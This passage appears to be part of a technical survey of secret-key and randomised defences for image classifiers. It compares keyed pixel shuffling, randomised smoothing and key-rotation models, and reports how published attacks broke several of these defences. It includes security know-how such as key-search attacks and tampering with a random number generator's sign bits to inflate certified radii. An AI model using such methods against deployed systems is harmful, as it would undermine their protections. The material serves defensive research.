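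Two other results cast doubt on commonly repeated explanations of the key's success. In the first, the fast gradient sign method, a crude one-step attack that doesn't try to minimise its changes, fooled the ordinary Fashion-MNIST classifier less often than the Carlini-Wagner attacks did. But it did more damage to the keyed classifier, whose accuracy fell to 72.5%. Carlini-Wagner attacks keep their changes as small as possible, so images that only just fool one network are a poor test of another.

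The 2019 paper also includes a version that sets groups of numbers to zero instead of flipping their signs. The groups were fixed in the experiment, so this version contained no secret. Under attack, it was still at most two percentage points less accurate than the keyed version with the same number of channels. Most of the measured protection therefore seems to come from altering the pictures and combining three networks, and little of it from the key.

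### Scrambling small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, retested the single permutation, which others had invented, with a different network. The network correctly classified 65.16% of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10 but only 9.99% of those from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly, to 62.63%, so the main problem they found was the low accuracy on unaltered pictures.

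Their own design leaves each part of the picture where it is and changes only the fine detail within it:

1. Cut the image into square blocks, for example 4 by 4 pixels.
2. Write the colour values of each block as a list. A 4-by-4 block with three colours gives 48 values.
3. Alter every list in the same way, as the key dictates.
4. Put the blocks back in their original places.

In the simplest version, pixel shuffling, the key specifies how to reorder the values in a block. For example, a greyscale picture might consist of two 2-by-2 blocks, and the key might move the first value in a block to third place, the second to first, the third to fourth and the fourth to second.

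| Block | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20, 40, 10, 30 |
| Right | 200, 210, 220, 230 | 210, 230, 200, 220 |

The left block is still dark and the right one is still bright, so the network still receives the broad layout of the picture. Four values have $4! = 24$ possible orders, one of which changes nothing. A colour block of the same size has 12 values and $12! = 479{,}001{,}600$ keys. A 4-by-4 colour block has 48 values and $48!$ keys, or about $1.2 \times 10^{61}$, equivalent to a random key of 203 bits.

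In a second version, bit flipping, the key picks half the values in a block and replaces each value $v$ with $255 - v$. If it picks the first and last values of the left block, the result is 245, 20, 30, 215. The number of keys for $n$ values is

$$\binom{n}{n/2} = \frac{n!}{(n/2)!\,(n/2)!},$$

which is about 32 trillion for a 4-by-4 colour block but only 924 for a 2-by-2 one. A computer could try all 924 very quickly. AprilPyone and Kiya report accuracy for the smaller blocks too, but they ran their key-search attacks only on 4-by-4 blocks.

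The third version, FFX encryption, also picks half the values, but replaces them using a table generated from a password. Brightness levels of 100 and 101 may therefore become unrelated numbers.

In most of the tests, the attacker has stolen the network's weights and knows the method, but he doesn't have the key and never sees the classifier's output under the right key. He picks a key at random and runs published attacks through it. The attack success rate below is the share of 1,000 correctly classified pictures that the most successful of six attacks caused the classifier to get wrong. Three of the six attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the other three measured the size of a change differently.

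| Version, 4-by-4 blocks | CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack | ImageNet accuracy, no attack | Highest attack success, CIFAR-10 | Highest attack success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.45% | 73.70% | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 72.41% | 5.0% | 6.26% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 72.63% | 5.3% | 6.56% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 72.18% | 3.9% | 5.77% |

These classifiers lost between one and four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and resisted almost every attack. With FFX encryption, CIFAR-10 accuracy under projected gradient descent was 91.48%, compared with 46.44% for a fast form of adversarial training. The comparison favours the keyed classifier because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not have the keyed classifier's key.

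Using the wrong key in the attacks may also have made the defence look stronger than it is. Two of the attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, and their success rates were close to zero. If the guessed key scrambles a picture so that the stolen network already misclassifies it, such an attack can stop at once and return the picture almost unchanged.

### Right keys and near misses

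None of these experiments includes an attacker with the right key. Against pixel shuffling, such an attacker could shuffle the picture, run an ordinary gradient attack on the network, and put the values back in order. Rearranging values doesn't alter the size of any change, so a change within 8/255 stays within 8/255. The attacker would in effect be attacking an ordinary, undefended network. The same reasoning applies to bit flipping, which only reverses the direction of a change. FFX encryption would be harder to attack because its table has no useful gradient, although attackers have often found substitutes for a missing gradient.

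An attacker may not need the exact key. AprilPyone and Kiya tested a search that starts from a random key and measures the stolen network's accuracy on 128 pictures. It then swaps each pair of positions in the key in turn, keeping a swap if accuracy improves. A key with 48 values has 1,128 pairs, so ten rounds take at most 11,280 trials.

For bit flipping, this was enough to raise the attack success rate to 77.76%, although there are 32 trillion possible keys. The attacker could improve the key piece by piece, using the network's accuracy to judge whether he was getting closer. AprilPyone and Kiya reply that the search works only if the attacker has the weights. But in their own threat model they assume that he has them, and that nobody can extract the key from the model.

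The search failed against pixel shuffling, with a success rate of 3.70%, about the same as random guessing. One likely reason is that the search starts further from the correct key. On average, a random guess at a bit-flipping key gets 24 of the 48 positions right, while a random shuffling order puts only one value in its correct place. A longer or better search might still succeed.

The attack also failed against FFX encryption (3.27%), which is harder to explain because the key has the same form as in bit flipping. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, reasoning that the choice doesn't matter. But a different password produces a different table, so the password may have protected this version.

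With larger blocks, the bit-flipping defence failed even when the attacker guessed the key at random. For 16-by-16-pixel blocks, the number of possible keys has about 230 digits, but projected gradient descent still succeeded 98.98% of the time, compared with 4.64% for 4-by-4 blocks. The attacks worked as well with the wrong key as with the right one, so the large number of keys gave no protection.

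### Keys that queries revealed

The owner of an image classifier might hope to keep its weights secret and let outsiders see only its answers. Designers of network intrusion detectors had already tried using secret keys when outsiders could see only a system's answers. Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) proposed KIDS, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Both the learned model and the suspicion score depend on a key, which should stop an attacker from working out what traffic will go unflagged.

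Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that anyone who could send requests to KIDS and get feedback could easily recover the key. Their attacks covered two kinds of access, and each needed only a small number of queries.

A simplified detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it splits each message into words at a secret set of characters, which is its key, and flags words it hasn't encountered before. The attacker joins two familiar words with a "#" and submits the result. If "#" is in the key, the detector splits the text into the two familiar words and lets the message through. If not, it treats the text as one long unfamiliar word and raises an alert. Each query reveals whether one character is in the key, so with 256 possible characters, 256 queries are enough to find the right key among $2^{256}$.

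The same thing happened to Anagram, a detector that models normal traffic through short sequences of bytes. Its randomised version processes each packet according to a secret mask. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) describes how an attacker can recover the mask by sending chosen inputs for a short time. Knowing the mask makes the detector easier to evade than if it had never used one, so a system whose key leaks can be worse off than one without a key. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure to these attacks.

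These detectors provide direct evidence from outside image classification, and the evidence against KIDS came from people other than its inventors. This evidence doesn't prove that a keyed image classifier leaks its key as readily. A neural network combines all the values in a picture before producing an output, so it's harder to design a query that tests one part of the key at a time.

The image papers provide little evidence that it is safe to let an attacker query the classifier. Taran and colleagues let the attacker see class labels in principle, but they didn't test an attack that used them to recover the key or train a copy of the classifier. AprilPyone and Kiya assume the attacker can't get the classifier's answers under the correct key, and even their query attacks use the attacker's own key.

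That assumption conflicts with one of their two plans for using the defence, in which the provider keeps the key, for instance inside a self-driving car. Anyone who can show the car a picture and observe its reaction gets an answer computed with the right key, and may be able to evade the classifier by trial and error without learning the key. In the other plan, the user supplies the key with each request. An outsider without the key gets only useless answers, but every legitimate user holds the key and can leak it.

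### What a new key costs

These keys are tied to a network's weights, so changing the key requires more training. AprilPyone and Kiya consider their key replaceable because the network can be retrained with a new one. Their CIFAR-10 network needed 200 passes through the training images. Their ImageNet network needed 15, starting from weights already trained on ordinary images.

In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), the same two researchers and a colleague tried to reduce the computation needed for each new key. They started with a vision transformer, a larger type of network, that others had trained on about 14 million pictures, and continued its training on ImageNet pictures with shuffled blocks. Adjusting all 86.57 million weights took about 900 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or 60 processor-hours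 per key. They consider training many classifiers from scratch infeasible but don't say how long it would take, so it is unclear how much time their method saves.

They also tried LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones, here 1.38 million. This took about 20 hours on a single processor. It used a third of the computing time, but the owner would wait longer for the result.

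The attacker knew the method, the architecture, the training data and the original pre-trained model, and built attacks either on that model or on a copy trained with a guessed key. The table gives accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with an attack budget of 4/255. The undefended network scored 85.10% without an attack and 0% under attack.

| Training | Block size | No attack | Attack built on the original model | Attack built with a guessed key |
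|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| All weights | 8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| All weights | 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

In MaungMaung and colleagues' tests, the defence in the last row offered almost no protection against an attacker who trained a copy with the wrong key, although it appeared the most robust of the six under the attack on the original model. The networks trained with less compute had different keys but still made the same mistakes.

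MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully capture the key's effect in the network's first layer. The architecture is another concern. This transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and its first layer takes weighted sums of the 768 colour values in each patch. A network can exactly cancel any shuffling inside a patch by shuffling that layer's weights to match. Training could produce networks that undo their keys there and behave identically afterwards. The results suggest that this didn't happen with full training, but nothing in the method prevents it.

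The researchers want to give every device its own key, so that someone who takes one device apart can't use the resulting attack on the others. Full training seems to achieve this against the attacks they tried. But at 60 processor-hours each, keys for 1,000 devices would take 60,000 processor-hours, and replacing them all after a leak would take the same time again.

### How the designs compare

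A secret key must be easy to replace and hard to extract through queries, and no single attack should work under most keys. The last column includes results from another CIFAR-10 test by AprilPyone and Kiya, in which the attacker trained one substitute network with his own key, used it to make attack images, and sent them to the real classifier.

| Design | Replaceable? | Non-extractable? | Free of shared attacks? |
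|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation | By retraining | Assumed, not tested | Not tested on a network with another key |
| Several keyed channels | By retraining the affected channels | Assumed, not tested | Not tested on networks with other keys |
| Pixel shuffling, 4-by-4 | By retraining | Survived one search with stolen weights; queries not tested | 5.07% success from one substitute |
| Bit flipping, 4-by-4 | By retraining | No, if the weights leak | 1.49% success from one substitute; larger blocks failed |
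| FFX encryption, 4-by-4 | By retraining | Survived one search with stolen weights; queries not tested | 6.41% success from one substitute |
| Pre-trained model, all weights | About 60 processor-hours | Not tested | Held up against one guessed key at a time |
| Pre-trained model, LoRA | About 20 processor-hours | Not tested | No |

Each scheme's inventors produced the results for image classifiers in this table, except for the retest of the single permutation. Inventors are likely to think of the attacks their design already anticipates, though the LoRA results show that they can test their own work harshly.

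Pixel shuffling with full training has the best record, but the low success rates in the last column come from attacks on one substitute at a time. AprilPyone and Kiya ran an attack that averaged over 30 keys, which succeeded 1.70% of the time against pixel shuffling. But their attack fed one network pictures altered under different keys, whereas a shared attack has to fool many networks, each trained with its own key. Attacks on one of XEnsemble's models rarely transferred to the others, yet the models failed completely against a joint attack.

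The equivalent test here would be to train ten networks, each with a different key, search for changes that fool all ten, and try the changed pictures on an eleventh. Training the ten networks with the 2023 method would take about 600 processor-hours.

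## Fresh randomness for each input

When the key of a keyed image classifier leaks, the owner has to train a new network, and anyone with the old key can use it until then. A defence can avoid this by drawing new random values for every input. Knowing the values used for one picture doesn't help an attacker with the next, so an insider has no long-lived secret to leak.

An insider can still disclose which models the system chooses from, how much noise it adds and how likely each option is. The defence has to work even if all of that leaks. XEnsemble could draw a new team of models for every query, but it failed completely once the attacker knew the pool it drew from.

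### Random models and random noise

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of using a pool of ten networks. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker held one of the networks and built targeted attacks on it with a budget of 0.03. That network classified 43.5% of the attack images correctly. A network picked at random for each query got 71.7% right, and a majority vote of all ten got 84.8%. The vote uses no randomness when it classifies an image, so the protection came mainly from the networks the attacker didn't have. But random choice takes much less computation, because it runs one network instead of ten.

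A defence can also randomise the input. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) added a random amount between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every colour value of a picture. They then reduced the number of colours or smoothed the picture, as in feature squeezing. The attacker in the table knew the classifier completely but nothing about the defence. Accuracy under attack is an average over nine to eleven attacks, depending on the dataset.

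| Pictures and squeezing method | Under attack, no noise | Under attack, with noise | No attack, no noise | No attack, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fewer colours | 20.6% | 49.2% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, median filter | 77.3% | 78.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet, fewer colours | 30.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, black and white only | 62.7% | 61.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The noise helped most where squeezing alone was weak. On ImageNet, noise without any squeezing scored 67.8%, so squeezing added almost nothing.

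Sharad and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and tried 100 ImageNet pictures. The attacks beat their method and two other randomised defences, but took more effort. Without noise, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to make the classifier assign a probability of 80% to a chosen wrong class. Reaching 60% took about 45 steps with $\delta = 0.1$ and about 140 with $\delta = 0.2$. The attacker also had to distort the pictures more. The researchers suggest that this may be enough protection when an attacker has to produce an input in real time, but 140 steps would not stop someone who has time to prepare.

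### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If the vote is too close, the system can decline to answer. For an ordinary classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\eta$ is noise drawn separately for each colour value from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

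Unlike the other defences in this section, smoothing comes with a proof. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, set out the result, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. No change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

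can alter the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $R$, the certified radius, is an ordinary straight-line distance between pictures.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spread that distance evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture could move each one by about 1.5 steps on the 255-step scale. Many experiments allow the attacker 4 or 8 steps, so the guarantee covers only small changes. It also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct.

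The proof doesn't rely on a secret, so $R$ stays the same even if an insider publishes the network, $\sigma$ and the whole procedure. The system has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, which takes a lot of computation. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies of one picture. Protection fades quickly beyond the radius. According to Dahiya and colleagues, Cohen's team found adversarial examples for ImageNet pictures with a probability of 17% at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius.

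### Attackers who try again

Suppose that one attempt gets past a defence with probability $p$, and that the defence draws new values independently each time. All of $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
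| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

If a defence draws fresh random values for each attempt and stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who keeps submitting the same input has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. With a fixed secret, the same input would always produce the same answer, so 50 attempts would achieve no more than one. Fresh values are, however, harder to extract than a fixed secret.

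The number of tries, $N$, depends on the setting. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition door may get three tries before a guard comes over, whereas a spammer can send 50 copies of an email for almost nothing. The formula applies to image classifiers, spam filters and language-model filters whose answers vary from one try to the next, but the measured success rates in this section all come from images.

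A company can limit the number of queries per account, although an attacker may open more accounts. It can also store its answer to each input and repeat it if the same input returns, but an attacker can then get a new random draw by changing one pixel by one step. The success rates that Sharad and colleagues report don't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because their scoring rules allow only one try for each starting picture.

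### A network with 64 arrangements

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) proposed a network with optional cleaning steps. Each step is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, which should remove some of the attacker's changes. There is one step before the first layer and one at each of seven layers, and the system randomly chooses which steps to switch on for each input.

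They count 64 arrangements and reason that an attack built for one of them has a 1-in-64 chance of being run against that arrangement, so the attacker needs 64 attempts on average. Eight switches actually give $2^8 = 256$ arrangements. By the formula above, the attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 44 attempts with 64 arrangements and about 177 with 256. A program could submit either number in minutes, so the correction makes little practical difference.

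The calculation also assumes that an attack built for one arrangement fails against all the others. Adam and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a smaller network with three cleaning steps and so eight arrangements. They built Carlini-Wagner attacks with all three steps switched on and tried the images on six other arrangements. Between 78% and 96% of the attacks still worked if the first cleaning step was on, but no more than 0.3% did if it was off, so the eight arrangements behaved more like two. If all eight were equally likely, these images would succeed at least 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% under the original assumption.

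An attack that built each image against many arrangements succeeded 98.4% of the time against the random defence, compared with 14.0% for images built on the network without any cleaning. This is a shared attack, and the attacker rarely needs a second try.

Adam and colleagues blame the small number of arrangements and believe that a network of 25 or more layers would have too many for such an attack. They didn't test this, and it seems doubtful, because the attacker doesn't have to visit every arrangement. The standard method, expectation over transformation, estimates the average gradient from a sample of $m$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_m$:

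$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'} L(f(x'; r_i), y).$$

Sharad and colleagues added noise to every pixel. This noise has far more possible values than 25 switches, but an attack of this kind still defeated it.

### When a random mixture beats one classifier

Averaging can also mislead the people who test a defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag found in 2022 that an attack on the average loss of several classifiers in effect targets a blend of them, which the defence may never use. Suppose a picture lies 0.9 units from the boundary of each of two classifiers, in directions at right angles, and the attacker can move it by 1 unit. Moving it straight towards one boundary fools that classifier, which a defence that chooses between the two at random will use half the time. The averaged gradient points between the two directions, and moving the picture 1 unit that way brings it only 0.71 units closer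 to each boundary. This fools neither classifier, so the tester records a perfect score that overstates how robust the defence is.

Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often, and keeps each new change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* had reported 55% accuracy for a random mixture on CIFAR-10 under the averaged attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Their attack reversed that result for all five architectures they compared.

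The 2020 paper's theorem, that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier in the worst case, assumes that the attacker incurs some penalty for altering many inputs or for altering them a lot. Under that assumption, no fixed classifier and fixed attack can each be the best response to the other. Once the attacker has moved inputs just across the boundary, the defender does better by changing how inputs in that zone are classified, which in turn changes the attacker's best move. If the defender mixes classifiers at random, the attacker has no single boundary to target.

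*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* lets the attacker randomise as well, and proves that an approximate equilibrium then always exists. At such an equilibrium, the defender could announce its mixture in advance and the attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing it. This removes the disadvantage that Goodfellow saw in having to commit to a defence before the attacker acts.

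A mixture still helps only if its classifiers are fooled by different changes to the input, and both theorems apply to a single attempt. If choosing between two classifiers at random, with equal probability, cuts the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 50%, four independent attempts raise it to 94%.

### Fixing the random values

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) concludes that designers should avoid randomness whenever possible. An attacker might have 100 images, each with a 5% chance of fooling a random defence. If the defence draws its random values once and keeps them, about 95 of the images will fail however often the attacker submits them. If it draws new values for each submission and the attacker submits every image 50 times, only about eight images will fail every time.

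Their argument holds only on average, though they state it as if it held for every image. If an image has a 60% chance of receiving the right label, fixing the random values leaves a 40% chance that the defence will always mislabel it. Fresh values would have been better for an image that is always mislabelled.

They tested the argument on randomised smoothing with an attacker who repeatedly submits unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures. For each picture, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, divided the results into groups, and treated the most common class in each group as one prediction. They compared this with a version that uses the same noise for every prediction. Against repeated attempts, fresh noise was less accurate at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies that the designers of smoothing had used. Because the pictures were unaltered, the experiment measures how ordinary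 mistakes add up. Pictures designed to fool the system would probably succeed sooner.

Lucas and colleagues also checked whether fixed values make a defence weaker against a single, carefully built attack. They ran projected gradient descent against random and fixed versions of three defences:

- With randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally accurate once the vote included five or more noisy copies.
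- With a defence that adds noise and then nudges the picture towards what its model considers realistic, the results were nearly identical.
- With DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match fresh noise.

They emphasise that the fixed version of DiffPure kept 76% of the original's robustness, but with a loss of 21 percentage points, the two are hard to call similar. Fresh noise may really protect DiffPure, or it may only have disrupted the attack. The result with three patterns makes the second explanation more likely, because an attacker who knew the patterns could average over all three. The comparison did not include that attack, so the 88% could be too high.

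If the noise is fixed, the proof for smoothing no longer applies. The certified radius assumes that the votes are a fair sample of all possible noise, whereas an attacker who knows the fixed noise can build an image against exactly those values. In the experiment, knowing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage, but that result covers only one attack and can't replace a proof. A larger vote with fresh noise may be a better compromise. The outcome then varies less between draws, so an attacker gains less from repeated attempts, and the certificate remains valid, though every query takes more computation.

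*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) suggests that fixed random values can come with a guarantee if there are enough of them. It analyses a classifier that draws several sets of random values once, in advance, and takes a majority vote over them for every input. With high probability, this classifier's loss under attack is close to that of the original randomised classifier. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it.

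Fixed answers also make testing easier. Lucas and colleagues compared a gradient attack with a grid search over small changes in one to six directions. On a non-random defence called k-Winners-Take-All, the grid search found 95% of the pictures that any of their methods could defeat, while a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. The gap was largely due to gradient masking. A company that needs randomness in the deployed system can still give its testers a fixed version, as Lucas and colleagues recommend.

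### Attacks on the random numbers

Software usually gets its random values from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An insider who copies the generator's current state can compute the values that come next. Sharad and colleagues limit the damage by choosing a new random seed for every query.

Someone with access to the generator can also alter it. Dahiya and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing this way, assuming an attacker who can't change the model or the data. They altered a generator in NumPy, a numerical library that many Python programs use. The generator produces 64 random bits at a time, which NumPy turns into one value from the bell curve. Eight bits select a slice of the curve, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 determine the position within the slice.

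One version of the attack changes only the sign bit. At its most extreme, it makes every negative value positive, so the noise can only brighten a picture. The smoothing procedure then samples a small part of the region around the input that it should cover, and can greatly overestimate the certified radius. Another version changes the bits that select the slice, which pulls the noise towards zero.

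Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The first two columns of results cover pictures that received the same class with and without the attack. The frequency test compares the numbers of ones and zeros in a million bits. The p-value comes from testing 5,000 noise values for normality, and NIST's guidance treats anything below 0.01 as a failure.

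| Generator | Radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest exaggeration | Frequency tests passed, out of 1,000 | p-value for normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | 991 | 0.203 |
| Sign bit, every negative value | 28% of pictures | 81 times | 0 | about $10^{-44}$ |
| Sign bit, some values | 9% | 18 times | 299 | 0.000002 |
| Slice bits, some values | 7% | 6 times | 309 | 0.045 |

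The one-bit attack is, as they describe it, extremely hard to detect, but only at its milder settings. The version that exaggerated a radius 81 times failed every frequency test. The largest exaggerations also come from single pictures, and a radius that starts close to zero can easily grow by a large factor. The milder attacks are still worrying, because they gave between 7% and 9% of pictures a seriously inflated guarantee without noticeably changing the classifier's accuracy.

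This is tampering rather than disclosure, and the person responsible doesn't need to know the defence's composition. Somebody who maintains a shared library, a build server or a cloud image could make the change, and every system that installed the update would receive it. Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent in cryptography. The US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness, and the security company RSA made that generator the default in one of its products.

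Several checks could reveal an altered generator:

- **Long tests of the raw bits.** A sound generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The frequency test and two related tests caught all the altered versions at a million bits, but the pass rates for the mildest versions fell clearly only above 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100.
- **Tests of the finished noise.** The sign-bit attacks failed the normality test, but the mildest slice-bit attack passed. Dahiya and colleagues found that no single normality test caught every attack reliably, and they recommend using several on about 100,000 values.
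- **A second generator.** The owner can recalculate a few certificates with noise from an unrelated program. A radius that shrinks sharply would be a reason to investigate.
- **A comparison with a trusted copy.** This can reveal a change to the library's files even if the output passes every statistical test.

The statistical tests are too slow to run on every query, since NIST's full suite takes hours. Comparing files is quick, but it fails if the same insider also controls the trusted copy, or if the alteration happens elsewhere, such as in the hardware. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want designers of critical systems to also secure the code that turns random bits into noise.

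## Storing, replacing and retiring keys

Unlike a defence that uses fresh randomness, a keyed classifier depends on a secret that lasts. The owner has to create the secret, store it, replace it and eventually destroy every copy.

### From generation to destruction

Cryptographers have well-established procedures for storing, replacing and retiring keys. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), the standard US guidance on encryption keys, describes the states a key passes through. A key is at first not yet in use, then becomes active, and is later deactivated, compromised or destroyed. The owner permits each key's use only for a set time, called its cryptoperiod, which limits what a thief gains from any one key. A deactivated key no longer protects new data, but the owner may still need it to read old data. According to MITRE's *Credential Rotation*, owners can change keys at fixed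 intervals or after a particular event, but must do so carefully to avoid interrupting the service.

A key built into a trained model complicates almost every stage:

| Stage | Encryption key | Key built into a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A computer produces it in a fraction of a second | The owner must also train and test a network for it |
| Storage | A protected store and a backup | Also configuration files, checkpoints and logs from training |
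| Use | Programs call on it to encrypt or decrypt | Every input passes through it |
| Rotation | New data gets the new key | The new key needs a new network |
| Revocation | Systems refuse the old key | The owner withdraws the old network, including from devices that are offline |
| Destruction | The owner erases all copies of the key | The owner also erases the old weights |

If a training script derives the key from a number in its configuration file, anyone who can read the file can regenerate the key. The script also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained network, and may write every setting to a log. Backup software then copies these files elsewhere. Old weights can also help an attacker find the key, as they did in AprilPyone and Kiya's search, which used bit flipping.

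If a new network misbehaves, engineers will probably restore the previous one. If the company replaced that network because its key had leaked, restoring it puts the leaked key back into use. The release system should therefore block any network whose key the company has revoked.

After a key is replaced, the new network needs to be tested for accuracy on ordinary inputs and for resistance to both attacks built with other keys and attacks that worked on the previous version. Anyone who runs these tests by hand may see the new key, so replacing a key can create new insiders unless the tests are automated.

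### Thirty-three days of exposure

Consider a hypothetical company whose analyst copies the key to a malware detector. The company notices after 30 days, cuts off the analyst's access, and spends three days training and testing a replacement. An outsider with the key can use it for 33 days. In general, the exposure is

$$E = d + r,$$

where $d$ is the time until the company notices and $r$ is the time it takes to replace the key.

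| Change to the example | Days of exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Retraining takes one day instead of three | 31 |
| A tested network with an unused key is ready | 30 |
| The company notices after 10 days | 13 |
| Keys change every 14 days; the analyst loses access after copying one | At most 14, and 7 on average |
| Keys change every 14 days; the analyst copies each new one immediately | 33 |

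Faster retraining saves three days at most, while noticing the leak sooner could save weeks. But the company knows least about $d$, because a leak doesn't change how the detector behaves. A fixed schedule helps because it works even if nobody notices the leak. The seven-day average holds if the leak is equally likely on any day and the next network is always ready on time.

The last row is the exception, because changing keys on a schedule protects against a former employee or a stolen backup, but not against somebody who can still open the key store. The company therefore has to remove the insider's access before it changes the key, or the insider will be able to read the new one too.

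Replacing a network's key every two weeks requires 26 keys a year. MaungMaung and colleagues needed 60 processor-hours for each key, so at that rate the network would need 1,560 processor-hours a year, not counting testing.

### How often to rotate

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, modelled this problem as a game between a defender and an attacker who can steal a whole key without the defender noticing. Either side can take control of the secret at any time by paying for a move. The defender's move is to replace the key, and the attacker's is to steal it. Whoever moved last is in control, but neither side knows who that is until it moves again.

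Suppose both sides move at regular intervals with random starting times, the defender $\alpha$ times a day and the attacker $\beta$ times a day. If the attacker moves at least as often, the chance that the defender moves between two given thefts is $\alpha/\beta$. When that happens, the defender controls the secret for half the interval on average. The same reasoning with the roles reversed covers a faster defender, so the defender's share of the time is

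$$x = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha}{2\beta} & \text{if } \alpha \le \beta, \\[2mm] 1 - \dfrac{\beta}{2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha > \beta. \end{cases}$$

A company that rotates its key every 14 days is in control of it 75% of the time if an attacker steals it every 28 days, and 25% of the time if the attacker steals it every seven days.

Rotation also costs something. If each new key costs as much as $C_D$ days of protection are worth, the defender's net benefit is $x - C_D\alpha$. For a known theft rate, this is highest when the number of days between rotations is

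$$\sqrt{\frac{2C_D}{\beta}}.$$

If a key is stolen every 28 days and a new one costs as much as 3.5 days of protection is worth, the best interval between key changes is 14 days. Cutting the cost to a quarter halves the interval to seven days. If a new key costs more than 14 days' protection, the company is better off not rotating keys, because they would cost more than they are worth. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that moving fast is a good strategy if the defender can make moves cheap.

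A real attacker would also adjust to the defender's schedule. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) works out what happens when the attacker steals keys and the defender replaces them at the rates that are best for each. Suppose each theft costs the attacker $C_A$ and each replacement costs the defender $C_D$. The defender's net benefit is $1 - C_D/C_A$ if $C_A$ is more than $C_D$, and zero otherwise. If stealing a key costs four times as much as replacing it, the benefit is 0.75. But someone who can copy the key file in a minute has almost no costs, while the company has to retrain a network every time it replaces the key. Such a company needs to make copying harder and retraining cheaper before replacing keys more often will help much.

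Jiao and colleagues then added an insider who takes or leaks a share $\gamma$ of whatever the defender controls. The insider may be malicious, careless or in the attacker's pay. The defender's net benefit becomes

$$(1-\gamma)x - C_D\alpha.$$

Even if rotation were free and continuous, the defender could keep at most $1-\gamma$. With the same cost ratio of four, a paid insider who leaks 30% reduces the benefit from 0.75 to 0.45.

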